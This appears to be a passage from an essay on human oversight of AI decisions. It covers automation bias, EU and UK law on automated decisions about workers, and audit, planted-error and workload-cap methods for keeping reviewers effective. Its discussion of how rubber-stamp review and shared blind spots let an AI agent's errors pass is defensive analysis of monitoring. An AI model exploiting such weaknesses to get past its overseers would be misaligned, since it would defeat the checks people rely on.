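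Other studies are more favourable to AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors using AI found adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that part of this gap arose because exposure to AI had already made the doctors worse at working without it. Zhou finds that hard to support without knowing whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI before. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, which covers 17,604 colonoscopies, also found a higher detection rate with AI (29.5% against 27.3%). The gain was mainly in very small adenomas, with no significant difference for advanced ones.

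Whether the reply works in colonoscopy therefore depends on which figures one believes. Suppose AI adds the full eight percentage points when it is on, and doctors who have got used to it lose six points when it is off. If $a$ is the share of colonoscopies with AI, a hospital finds more adenomas overall as long as

$$8a>6(1-a),$$

or whenever AI is on in more than 43% of them. With the Polish figures, the hospital would find fewer even if AI were always on.

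The lead's case is different, because the lead is there to catch what the agent misses. Suppose a lead working alone would miss 10% of the bad photographs, and the agent misses only 2%. If a skilled lead catches half of the agent's misses, only 1% get through. Once the lead has lost that skill, 2% get through. That is still a fifth of what the lead would miss alone, but twice as many errors reach the training set as before. This may be acceptable for boxes that are slightly too large, but less so for cyclists left unlabeled.

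Someone also has to show that the agent is reliably better, and show it again whenever the company updates the agent or changes the guidelines. The people who test it must be able to label photographs correctly without help, but they don't all have to be leads. A few practised labellers could test an agent that supervises 200 workers. Removals are harder to test because the company often has no agreed right answer to compare with the decisions of the agent and the lead. A worker who disputes a removal also needs someone who can open the photographs and tell whether the agent was wrong.

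## What the law counts as human review of decisions about workers

A worker who disputes a removal may have a legal right to a human review, but how much that right helps depends on what counts as a review. Suppose a labelling company with tens of thousands of workers has its supervising agent propose suspensions, and one reviewer confirms 400 a day. If the reviewer spends six hours a day checking them, each suspension gets 54 seconds. The company can show that a person approved every suspension, but a suspended worker could reasonably doubt that anyone read the file.

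### Decisions based solely on software

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts automated decisions about people. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) lists four conditions for the rule to apply: there is a decision, it is based on automated data processing, it is based *solely* on that processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Losing an account that provides most of someone's income easily meets the last condition.

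The rule has three exceptions, including the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on consent must still let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human reconsider it.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement took a decision outside Article 22, a company could avoid the rule by paying someone to click "confirm". European privacy regulators have therefore said that the involvement must be meaningful. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch legal commentary, explains that it can't be merely symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

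### What Uber's reviewers did

Uber permanently closed the accounts of four drivers it accused of fraud. According to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* (van Helden, 2021), Uber alleged that some drivers had collected cancellation fees by posing as both driver and passenger, and that others had manipulated the app to pick out the expensive rides. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions.

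Uber replied that the software only raised the suspicion. It said that a specialist team then investigated each case, using internal protocols and the team's own experience, and that two members had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation and found meaningful human intervention.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. Uber's messages didn't specify what the drivers had done. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that there were also no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it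 permanent.

The court concluded that Uber had not shown the human role to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) notes that the court also considered the team's location in Kraków. That seems a weak reason by itself, since someone in Kraków can read a file as carefully as someone in London. The lack of any contact with the drivers is stronger evidence that the human role was symbolic.

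The fourth driver lost because Uber had explained what the alleged fraud was and held a personal interview before closing the account, which was enough to make real human involvement plausible. An interview can reveal facts missing from the software's record, such as a fault in the driver's phone. But the court was deciding whether a person had taken part, and a person can hold an interview and still defer to the software.

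The ruling therefore only partly protects workers against automation bias. Nobody measured how many false accusations the Kraków team caught. Uber lost because it couldn't show what its staff had contributed, so a company with the same procedure and better records might have won. Requiring two people to agree also protects workers less than it seems. If each person independently stopped 30% of false accusations, together they would stop 51%, but two people who trust the same software will tend to miss the same ones. In Skitka's flight simulator, pairs did no better than students who flew alone.

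The appeal court also ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the automated decisions, and rejected trade secrecy as a reason for withholding all of it. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply and imposed penalties of €584,000, plus €4,000 a day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

A collective action that began in 2026 concerns everyday decisions instead of dismissals. The Dutch foundation WIE International accuses Uber of setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without any human involvement. Its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the writ, covers drivers in seven countries since December 2020. The foundation's economists estimate that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. The court has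 not yet tested these figures.

### When a score is already the decision

A related European case makes it harder to claim human review when the reviewer always follows the software. Schufa, a German credit agency, scores people, and banks use the scores when deciding on loans. In March 2023, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice argued that the score itself is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Biber explains that the bank's own decision is then little more than a formality. The court took the same view in December 2023.

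The same reasoning could apply to the supervising agent. If the agent gives every worker a risk score and the reviewer suspends everyone above 80, the score effectively determines who is suspended. A company whose reviewer handles 400 suspensions a day, spends 54 seconds on each file and has no contact with the workers would struggle to show that the reviewer added anything. But Article 22 doesn't specify how many cases are too many, so each dispute would depend on the evidence.

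The Amsterdam appeal court held that the GDPR's right to an explanation of an automated decision applies only if the decision is fully automated. Metikoš criticises this reading because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and prefers the Austrian privacy regulator's broader one. Under the court's reading, a company whose human review is just enough to count as meaningful avoids both Article 22's restriction on automated decisions and the duty to explain them.

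### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) largely removes that advantage because it covers decisions that software "supports" as well as those it makes. The directive applies to companies that organise paid work for clients at least partly through a website or app and use software to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It covers work done in the EU, wherever the company is based. A labelling contractor with workers in the EU would usually be covered, but an ordinary warehouse or a shop like Andon Market probably wouldn't.

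Article 10 requires a platform to have enough people to oversee these decisions effectively. They must have the necessary competence, training and authority, including the authority to overrule the software. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing this work. This protection could help reviewers who would otherwise confirm a doubtful decision to remove a worker because they fear punishment, but they could still face a form that makes overruling the software slower than confirming its decision.

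A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's contract or account, and any other decision that harms the worker as much. A supervising agent could leave a worker's account open but send the worker almost no work, and a court might have to decide whether that is equally harmful. Refusing to pay for a task isn't listed either, although the platform must give written reasons for it.

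Article 11 sets out what a worker can demand:

| Situation | What the platform must provide | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Software took or supported a decision | An explanation, and a trained contact person to discuss it with | Without undue delay |
| The platform restricts, suspends or closes an account, refuses payment, or changes the worker's contractual status | Written reasons | The day the decision takes effect |
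| The worker requests a review | A precise, reasoned reply in writing | Two weeks after the request |
| The decision infringed the worker's rights | A correction, or compensation if correction is impossible | Two weeks after the decision |

Read literally, the last deadline is odd, because a worker who requests a review ten days after a suspension could receive the reply after the time for correcting the suspension has run out. Although Article 11 is titled "Human review", it doesn't specify who must carry out the review or require a different person from the one who confirmed the suspension. It also excludes people who count as business users under a separate EU regulation on online platforms.

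Other articles require national law to protect workers who complain from retaliation, and require platforms to give workers a way to contact each other privately, without monitoring the conversations. In the labelling project, such a channel would help four workers with the same complaint about scooters find out that the agent had probably misread the rule.

It is unclear whether the directive would stop one reviewer from confirming 400 suspensions a day. A person has formally taken each decision, and the text doesn't define how much thought that requires. The stronger objection is that one reviewer isn't enough staff for *effective* oversight, since giving each file 20 minutes would take about 22 people. But the directive doesn't specify how many reviewers are enough, and a platform could claim that its cases are simple.

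The right to a reply may put more pressure on the company than the staffing rule does. If a tenth of the suspended workers request a review and each reply takes half an hour, the company needs 20 hours of work a day, more than three people's worth. It could have the agent draft the replies, as it could with the original reasons, but a worker could at least challenge a reply that ignores the evidence. The right to a reply would not help workers who don't complain.

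The directive's rule on evaluation comes closest to requiring a search for errors. At least every two years, a platform must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how individual decisions have affected workers. If it finds a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of someone's rights, it must take the steps needed to prevent such decisions, which may include changing the software or stopping its use. The evaluation might uncover a group of wrongful suspensions, but the platform doesn't have to measure how many such suspensions its reviewers prevented, and a careless reviewer could stay in place for two years between evaluations.

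Breaches of these articles can lead to fines up to the GDPR's upper limit of €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### National law at the December 2026 deadline

Most workers in the EU can't yet rely on the directive. The GDPR applies directly, but a directive generally binds private companies only once a country has written it into national law. Countries had until 2 December 2026 to do this. As of late November, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done it, according to Human Rights Watch. Eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft, and France's labour minister had acknowledged that France would miss the deadline.

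On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", The Brussels Times reports. The Commission can now open proceedings against countries that are late, and the EU's Court of Justice can eventually fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million over a late law to protect whistleblowers. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for the directive, suspects that some governments are waiting because they hope the EU will weaken it, as employers' groups have requested. Until the national laws take effect, a courier in Berlin who loses an account has to argue about the meaning of "solely", as the Uber drivers did.

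### The AI Act's warning about automation bias

The EU's AI Act covers ordinary employers as well as platforms. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), its "high-risk" category includes AI systems used for recruitment, employee monitoring, performance evaluation, promotion, task allocation and dismissal. A supervising agent that scores labellers and proposes removals would do several of these.

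Article 14 requires the *provider*, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively and remain aware of their own automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the company that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias.

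This division poorly matches the causes of the problem. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the employer decides how many cases the reviewer gets, which affects how tired they become. The provider could put a clear warning on every suspension without giving the reviewer any more time to review it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should also have to enable awareness of the bias, at least as far as they control its causes, but acknowledge that this is an interpretation of the Act.

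Awareness is also a weak remedy, since planted errors still lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan after their AI course. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will do little more to meet the duty than put a notice in the manual. They also see a risk that a provider anxious to comply might design a system that encourages people to overrule it too often. In the labelling project, overruling the system too often would harm the company if a careless labeller stayed on, but it could benefit a suspended worker.

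Automation bias would be difficult to prove in court. One bad confirmation could be an ordinary mistake, so a court would usually need evidence from many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier expect this evidence to come mainly from expert witnesses, who could look at what the reviewers knew about the bias and check the time stamps on their decisions. For the reviewer with 400 suspensions a day, the time stamps would show a confirmation every 54 seconds for hours, which would at least suggest that the reviewer wasn't opening the files.

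Time stamps still can't show which suspensions were wrong, and people may disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from hiring. A provider promises that its software will select candidates from every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest selection rate. The software then picks four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which misses the target, but with so few candidates an overseer could reasonably consider the selection fair. A dispute over removing a worker can be just as hard to settle.

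These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them for employment systems to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date doesn't depend on whether the technical standards are ready. But a system in use before then falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The labelling company could therefore buy its agent in 2026 and stay outside these duties until a major redesign. Companies often replace an agent's underlying language model, so whether that counts as a major redesign could matter a great deal.

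### A looser rule in Britain

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its version of Article 22. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), the law now permits solely automated decisions unless they use especially sensitive data. A company must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and a government minister can define what counts as meaningful.

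In the case of the 400 suspensions, workers get these safeguards only if 54 seconds don't count as meaningful involvement. The company may then still suspend people, but it has to hear their objections and provide a human review when they ask for one. Workers could therefore be better off if the company admitted that nobody was really checking. A minister could fix this by requiring reviewers to study the evidence or spend a minimum time on each case, but could also set the standard so low that a click would satisfy it.

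### Whether a weak review is worse than none

None of these rules limits the number of cases per reviewer, although a cap would be easy to write into law. They also don't require a company to show that its reviewers catch errors. They mostly regulate the conditions for a good review, such as training and authority, so someone else has to find out whether a good review took place.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that these policies can do harm. They assume that people can oversee algorithms, but the evidence suggests that people usually can't do it well enough. The promise of a human check makes flawed systems look acceptable, so governments adopt systems they might otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, they can blame the person who was supposed to catch it, much as in a moral crumple zone. Of the 19 policies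 on solely automated decisions that Green examined, 12 give people an explicit right to human intervention.

Green was writing about governments, but the argument also applies to a company accused of firing people by algorithm. The company can answer that a human decides every case, which would be formally true even if there were 400 a day. The claim that people can't oversee algorithms needs qualification. The Kenyan clinicians and the most experienced readers of brain scans, for example, rejected many of the AI's errors. People can catch errors if they have the knowledge and time, so a legal requirement for review could be useful if it secured both.

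One reply to Green is that human review has purposes besides accuracy. In 2019 an Italian court considered software that had sent thousands of teachers to the wrong posts. Biber reports that the court held that even a perfect program could never fully replace a person's judgment. If a worker is entitled to have a person consider their case, evidence about error rates doesn't remove that entitlement, but a reviewer with 54 seconds and no contact with the worker hardly satisfies it.

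A stronger reply is that oversight rules let workers challenge a review that exists only on paper. Laux and Ruschemeier, who weren't responding to Green, stress that the AI Act requires oversight to be *effective*. They take this to mean that authorities should judge a company by whether its measures work, not by whether it has informed its staff. The Uber drivers won on a similar basis. Uber had used its reviewers to justify the closures, but the appeal court examined what those reviewers had done and decided it wasn't enough. The drivers could not have made this argument without a rule that separated human decisions from automated ones.

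This reply shows that oversight rules don't have to legitimise bad systems, but it depends heavily on someone going to court. The first court believed Uber, and the three drivers waited another two years for a different ruling. Most suspended workers can't afford to litigate for that long. Green would instead require a government agency to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and to submit the plan to public review. An equivalent rule for employers would make the labelling company test its reviewer on suspensions with known errors before anyone lost an account. Testing would take the company some time, but it would spare workers from having to discover the failures themselves.

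## Ways to keep the human check working

An employer that tests its reviewer before launch still has to check whether the review works a year later, when the group has grown and the reviewer has got used to the agent. The simplest way is to recheck a random sample of the agent's decisions.

### Random audits

In a random audit, the lead selects photographs at random from everything the agent passed, rather than from the escalation queue. The lead labels each one without seeing the agent's score, then compares the label with the score.

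Suppose 2% of the passed photographs are wrong. Each random draw then has a 98% chance of being a good photograph, and $n$ draws have a $0.98^n$ chance of all being good. For the sample to include at least one error with 95% probability, that chance has to fall to 5%:

$$0.98^n\le 0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98}=148.3.$$

The lead therefore needs to check 149 photographs, which takes about 75 minutes at 30 seconds each. If the lead notices only half of the errors, each photograph has a 1% chance of revealing one, so the lead needs to check 299 photographs, which takes about two and a half hours.

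The number of workers doesn't appear in the formula. Ten workers finish 200 photographs a day and 10,000 workers finish 200,000, but a randomly drawn photograph is equally likely to be wrong in both projects. The lead of the small project could check only 105, because that is more than half of the day's work. Few other checks take the same effort for a huge group as for a small one.

If the lead finds nothing wrong in 149 photographs, the company can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 2%. If the lead finds three errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to nearly 6%, so a sample this size is useful for detecting a problem but too small to measure the error rate precisely.

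The audit also does little for any particular worker, because a sample of 149 photographs leaves out at least 9,851 of 10,000 workers. If the agent misjudged every photograph from 20 of the workers, perhaps because they all use an unusual camera setting, the audit would have only a 26% chance of including even one, since those photographs are 0.2% of the total. A lead who found one would probably take it for an isolated mistake. Checking 149 photographs from every worker would take 12 hours for ten workers and more than 12,000 hours for 10,000.

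To check for wrong flags, the company should draw a separate sample from the photographs the agent returns. If the agent returns 5% of photographs, 149 draws from all its decisions will include only about seven returns. Every worker the agent removes needs someone to read their file and a right to appeal, because auditing a sample doesn't help workers whose cases aren't in it.

### Planted errors

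An audit tests the agent. The company can test the lead by planting errors in the queue and counting how many the lead catches.

Airports do this to the screeners who inspect X-rays of hand luggage. In *threat image projection*, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who sees a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image.

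In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, to find out how many planted images each screener has to see before the scores are reliable. Some images are harder than others, so a screener can get a low score through bad luck. With about 100 images per screener, roughly 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Buser and colleagues consider that enough for a rough comparison, but recommend at least 80% before a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 80% took 214 images on average, and reaching 90% took 481.

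The numbers rose over the four years because the screeners caught more of the images. Once nearly everyone scores above 90%, the test can't distinguish good screeners from very good ones, so the airport needs harder images.

The scores also predicted performance against real objects. In nearly 1,200 covert tests, people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint, and the screeners caught 79% of the items. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% better odds of catching the real item. But screeners caught a larger share of planted images than of real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean a screener would stop 90% of real threats. Some planted images are too easy because they look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample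 of planted images, and a substantial minority showed visible artifacts or implausible scenes.

Planted errors may also improve attention by making errors seem less rare. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, 32 students searched screens of letters for a rare T or O. They found 68% of the targets in ordinary runs and 76% in runs with extra planted ones. But planting mainly helps people find the kind of error that was planted. In another of their experiments, when all the planted targets were Ts, students got no better at finding Os, and vice versa. A labelling company that plants only missing cyclists shouldn't expect its lead to get better at noticing mislabelled scooters. It could use the random audits to find new kinds of error and then plant copies of them.

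A quarter of the screens in those runs were planted, compared with about 3% of the bags at the airport. A company could hardly fill a quarter of its lead's day with fake work, so it should expect a smaller benefit to the lead's attention, if any.

If 3% of checks contain planted errors, a lead who makes 720 checks a day would see about 22 of them daily and more than 100 within a week. A lead who decides five removals a week would need about 13 years to see 100. For removals, the company would do better to spend an afternoon testing the lead on old cases whose correct answers it has since established, though the lead will know it is a test.

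The company has to keep planted labels out of the training set and planted accusations away from real workers. It should also plant some cases in which the agent is right, because a lead who overrules everything would catch every planted error. The company can then use the catch rate to decide how large its audits need to be. If a lead catches half of a realistic set of planted errors, the audit needs the sample of 299.

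### Judging first, and warnings about AI error

Planted errors can reveal automation bias but may not correct it. One possible remedy is to hide the agent's answer until the lead has entered a provisional decision. If the answer and the decision differ, the lead has to look again, and already has their own judgment to defend.

This is easy to arrange for photographs but harder for removals, because the lead knows the agent has proposed a removal when a file appears in the queue. The company could mix in the files of workers the agent hadn't flagged, and hold back the agent's summary until the lead has read the evidence. That would take a good deal of the lead's time, so it makes more sense for audits and serious decisions than for every score.

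Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, give an idea of how much harm an early look at the AI's answer can do. They asked people to pretend to be clinicians and classify 60 tissue samples as healthy or diseased, depending on whether dark or light cells were more common. Each sample came with an AI recommendation, which was right for 50 samples and wrong for the other ten, all of which had the same 60–40 mix of cells. The participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

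Some participants received a warning at the start. In the first experiment, the warning was either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong or that 80% were correct. In the other two, it was a general statement that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What people were told | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
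|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% are correct | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the third experiment, people who never saw a recommendation got 4% of these samples wrong, while those who saw one got about a third wrong. A lead who judges before seeing the AI's recommendation should therefore be much more likely to start with the right answer, at least on a task this easy. But nobody in the experiment judged a sample first and then saw the recommendation, so the experiment can't show how many people would have changed a right answer to a wrong one.

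The last column suggests a limit to judging first. After the AI was removed, people who had used it without a warning still made its mistake in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. A lead who has worked with an agent for a year may likewise repeat its mistakes even when judging without it. Someone who doesn't normally work with the agent would be a better auditor.

The evidence for warnings is mixed. The general warning cut errors by nearly half in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. After the AI was turned off, the difference between the warned and unwarned groups (15% versus 24%) wasn't statistically significant either. Vicente and Matute infer a benefit because the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI, while the warned group didn't. That is weaker evidence than a clear difference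 between the warned and unwarned groups. In the first experiment, the wording "20% are wrong" seemed to work better than "80% are correct", but that difference could also be due to chance.

The labelling company might as well tell its lead that one score in fifty is wrong, rather than that 98% are right, since the warning takes only one sentence. But it shouldn't rely on the warning for much. These sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, and a lead who sees the same notice above every case for months will probably stop reading it.

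### Forbidding reviewers to use AI

A company can go further and stop its reviewers from using AI at all. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, describes projects in which contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers to help improve it. Some of these projects have more than 10,000 contractors. Other contractors review the raters' work, partly to catch anyone who used AI to do it.

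The reviewers may not use AI either. The ban covers translation tools, the writing assistant Grammarly, and software that claims to detect AI-written text, which the instructions call unreliable. Reviewers look instead for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI text, and very fast work, and the instructions tell them to judge the overall pattern. Contractors told Cox that people lose their place on a project all the time for using AI.

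The company has good reason for the ban, since it is paying for human judgment. If raters and reviewers both ask a chatbot, the company gets the chatbot's opinion three times, and a shared error would look like agreement. The ban also keeps reviewers in practice.

But the projects are a hard case because they are so large that a reviewer without software can read only a small share of what thousands of people write. Some of the banned tools could also help without making the judgment for the reviewer. For example, a reviewer who thinks in Spanish could use a translator to explain a decision clearly in English. Instead of banning these tools, a company could require reviewers to record their verdicts unaided and then let them use software for the write-up, though it would have to trust them to follow that order.

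Reviewers who rely on style and speed can also flag many honest raters. Suppose 5% of 10,000 raters use AI, and reviewers suspect 80% of those but also 5% of the honest ones. They would suspect 400 people correctly and 475 wrongly. Cox doesn't report the real error rates, and an employer may investigate before it removes anyone. But the instructions tell reviewers not to explain to raters why they suspect AI, because that would help cheaters hide it. An honest rater who works quickly or uses a lot of dashes would struggle to answer an accusation without knowing the reasons for it.

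A ban also doesn't ensure that people pay attention. Another contractor, who has worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they choose between answers at random or deliberately pick the worst one. Planting pairs in which one answer is obviously better would expose that habit, whether or not the rater used AI.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Approval fatigue comes from a long run of small requests, so an obvious remedy is to send the lead fewer of them. The lead could approve the agent's interpretation of the scooter rule before the agent applies it, a decision that merits thought, instead of confirming 200 scores on scooter photographs. People who use coding agents reject plans far more often than individual permission requests, though closer reading may not be the only reason.

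Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) argue in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that routine approval of every output isn't really oversight, because a person who approves by habit won't stop anything. They followed eight university tutors for three months as the tutors reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors disliked the repetition and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to focus on made the work more stimulating, but they were still unsure whether it mattered. Their doubt was reasonable, because the course had used their feedback to update the assistant only once.

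*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier set of workshops in which experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases, where a point might change the grade. Both studies are small and mostly about how the work feels. They suggest that people would prefer fewer, more meaningful decisions, but not that people would catch more errors that way.

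A larger decision also does more damage when it is wrong. If the lead approves a bad scooter rule, the agent will apply it to every scooter. A rule can sound sensible and still fail in practice, so the agent should show the lead how the rule would apply to 20 real photographs, including some awkward ones. A bundle of small decisions isn't a larger decision in this sense. A button that confirms 50 suspensions at once saves clicks, but the lead still has 50 files to read and can more easily skip them.

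### Workload caps

None of these measures helps a lead who has only seconds for work that takes minutes. A cap on the number of cases per day does, and the United States has had one for cervical-cancer screening since a 1988 law. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, traces the cap to a newspaper report about laboratories that gave staff an incentive to rush, with some screeners paid by the case or given quotas of more than 200 slides a day.

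The law allows one person to screen at most 100 slides in a day of at least eight hours, which leaves 4.8 minutes for each. Someone who screens for four hours may do only 50. The laboratory must also set each screener's own limit, based on their performance, and reconsider it every six months. Some states are stricter. A draft standard from New York's Wadsworth Center (2026) allows 80 cervical slides, or six minutes each.

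Laboratories also have to recheck at least 10% of the slides that screeners call negative, since any missed cancers would be among them. An earlier proposal from the Wadsworth Center (2016) combines randomly chosen slides with slides from higher-risk patients, and counts them towards the rechecker's daily limit. A company that adds audits to its lead's job without removing other work should likewise count the audits towards a daily limit.

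A fixed percentage suits the labelling project less well than a laboratory, which uses the recheck to judge each screener as well as the whole operation. With ten workers, 10% of a day's output is 20 photographs. If 2% of labels are wrong, a sample that size has a 33% chance of including at least one error. With 10,000 workers, 10% is 20,000 photographs, far more than the audit needs.

Ann Moriarty, a pathologist whom Paxton interviewed, says the cap of 100 had no scientific basis, though later studies found that screeners miss more abnormalities as their daily volume rises. She still considers the cap one of the main reasons quality has improved since 1988, but other reforms came in at the same time, so nobody can say how much it contributed. She thinks much less of the official competence tests. They use unusually clear slides, and people have become better at passing them without necessarily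 getting better at their daily work. This is a good reason to hide planted errors among ordinary cases.

A cap can also turn into a quota. The federal rules forbid laboratories to use it as a performance target, but Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector, estimates that at least 95% of screeners have a personal limit set at the maximum. He adds that laboratories that exceed the limit have never noticed before an inspection. When inspectors find a breach, the laboratory must screen all of that day's slides again, which gives laboratories a reason to keep count.

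The rules became harder to apply once machines did part of the work. In 2003 the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, approved a machine that selects 22 small areas of each slide for a person to examine (Faison, 2012). If the person sees nothing abnormal in those areas, the review ends. Otherwise, they examine the whole slide. The FDA set a limit of 200 slides a day for this machine and 170 for a later competitor, but laboratories and inspectors disagreed about how to count slides that needed both a partial and a full review.

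In 2010 the FDA settled the matter by counting work instead of slides. Looking only at the selected areas counts as half a slide, a full examination as one, and both as one and a half, up to a total of 100. If one slide in five needs both, the average slide counts as

$$0.8\times0.5+0.2\times1.5=0.7,$$

and a screener may finish 142 in a day. The supervising agent's escalations could work the same way, with more of the limit set aside for a disputed removal than for a doubtful box.

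When a machine-assisted slide counts as half a slide, the screener has only 2.4 minutes for it. In a presentation to a federal advisory committee, Birdsong (2012) reported a consensus among the main professional societies that the upper limits for machine-assisted work were too high and made screeners miss abnormalities. Machine assistance became a reason to allow more slides per person before anyone had established how many a person could safely screen. A company does much the same when it introduces a supervising agent and then triples the size of its lead's group.

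People may also never see what the machine leaves out. Innolitics' *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm* describes a newer system that shows the reviewer a gallery of cells an AI has selected from the slide. A reviewer who is uncertain should go back to the slide itself, but if the AI left the abnormal cell out of the gallery, the reviewer may have no reason to be uncertain.

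For the labelling project, a cap of 18 removals a day would give the lead 20 minutes for each and fill a six-hour day. The cap works only if any further cases wait until the lead can review them. If the agent's proposals take effect when the lead runs out of time, those cases get no review instead of a hurried one. Making cases wait means the company must add leads or accept slower decisions, and a worker whose account is blocked in the meantime is also harmed by the delay.

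### Letting a second automated check replace routine approval

If people approve nearly everything, a company might let another AI system handle routine approvals. The case for this is strong where the two have been compared directly. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers refused. Automation also gives the lead more time for audits and difficult cases.

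The main objection is that the second system may have the same blind spots as the first. Suppose the agent wrongly passes 2% of photographs and the second check catches 89% of the errors it is given. If the two systems fail independently, only 0.22% of photographs are still wrong. But suppose half of the agent's errors come from an ambiguous guideline that both systems misread. The second check catches none of those and 89% of the rest, so the remaining error rate is

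$$1\%+0.11\times1\%=1.11\%,$$

five times as high. The company can't see the difference from the two systems' scores, because they agree about the errors they share. A rush of agreement might even make the dashboard look better.

A company can reduce the overlap by using a different model from a different developer as the second system and having it work from the original photographs. It could also give the second system a different job. In 1995, according to PathologyOutlines, a company introduced a machine that rechecked cervical slides for abnormalities that people had missed when screening them. Because a person had already looked at the whole slide, the machine added a second opinion without influencing the first. The later machines choose what the person sees, which saves more labour but makes the two opinions less independent.

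Human approvers share blind spots with the agent too. A lead who has read the same ambiguous guideline and follows the agent's summary is hardly an independent check, so a poor human check isn't a good reason to reject a better automated one. A person can add evidence from outside both systems by, for example, talking to a worker or checking how the finished data affected the car.

Someone also has to audit the second check, and a third AI system would itself need auditing. The audit needs people who label a random sample without seeing either system's answer. The sample has to grow as the systems improve. Revealing at least one error with 95% probability takes 149 photographs when 2% are wrong, but about 1,360 when 0.22% are, which is more than 11 hours of work. A company that has saved its lead hours of clicking can use some of that time for an occasional audit, and labelling photographs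 from scratch is better practice for the lead than approving scores. If the company instead uses all the saved time to give the lead a larger group, it will have no good way of knowing whether the replacement was safe.

It is therefore reasonable to replace routine approval of photographs if the company keeps up the audits and can relabel any mistakes. The same argument doesn't apply to decisions to remove workers. These are much rarer, so a person can read each file, and a mistake can take away someone's income even if the average error rate is low. European law on platform work also requires a human to make these decisions.

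### What an organisation should measure

The catch rate on planted errors is the most direct measure of whether the human check works. A company should count wrong passes and wrong flags separately, because a lead may be good at spotting missing cyclists and still confirm every low score. It should also report how often the lead overruled the agent on planted cases where the agent was right. With 100 planted errors, a catch rate of 70% is accurate to within about nine percentage points, so a fall from 70% to 66% in one month is weak evidence that the check has got worse.

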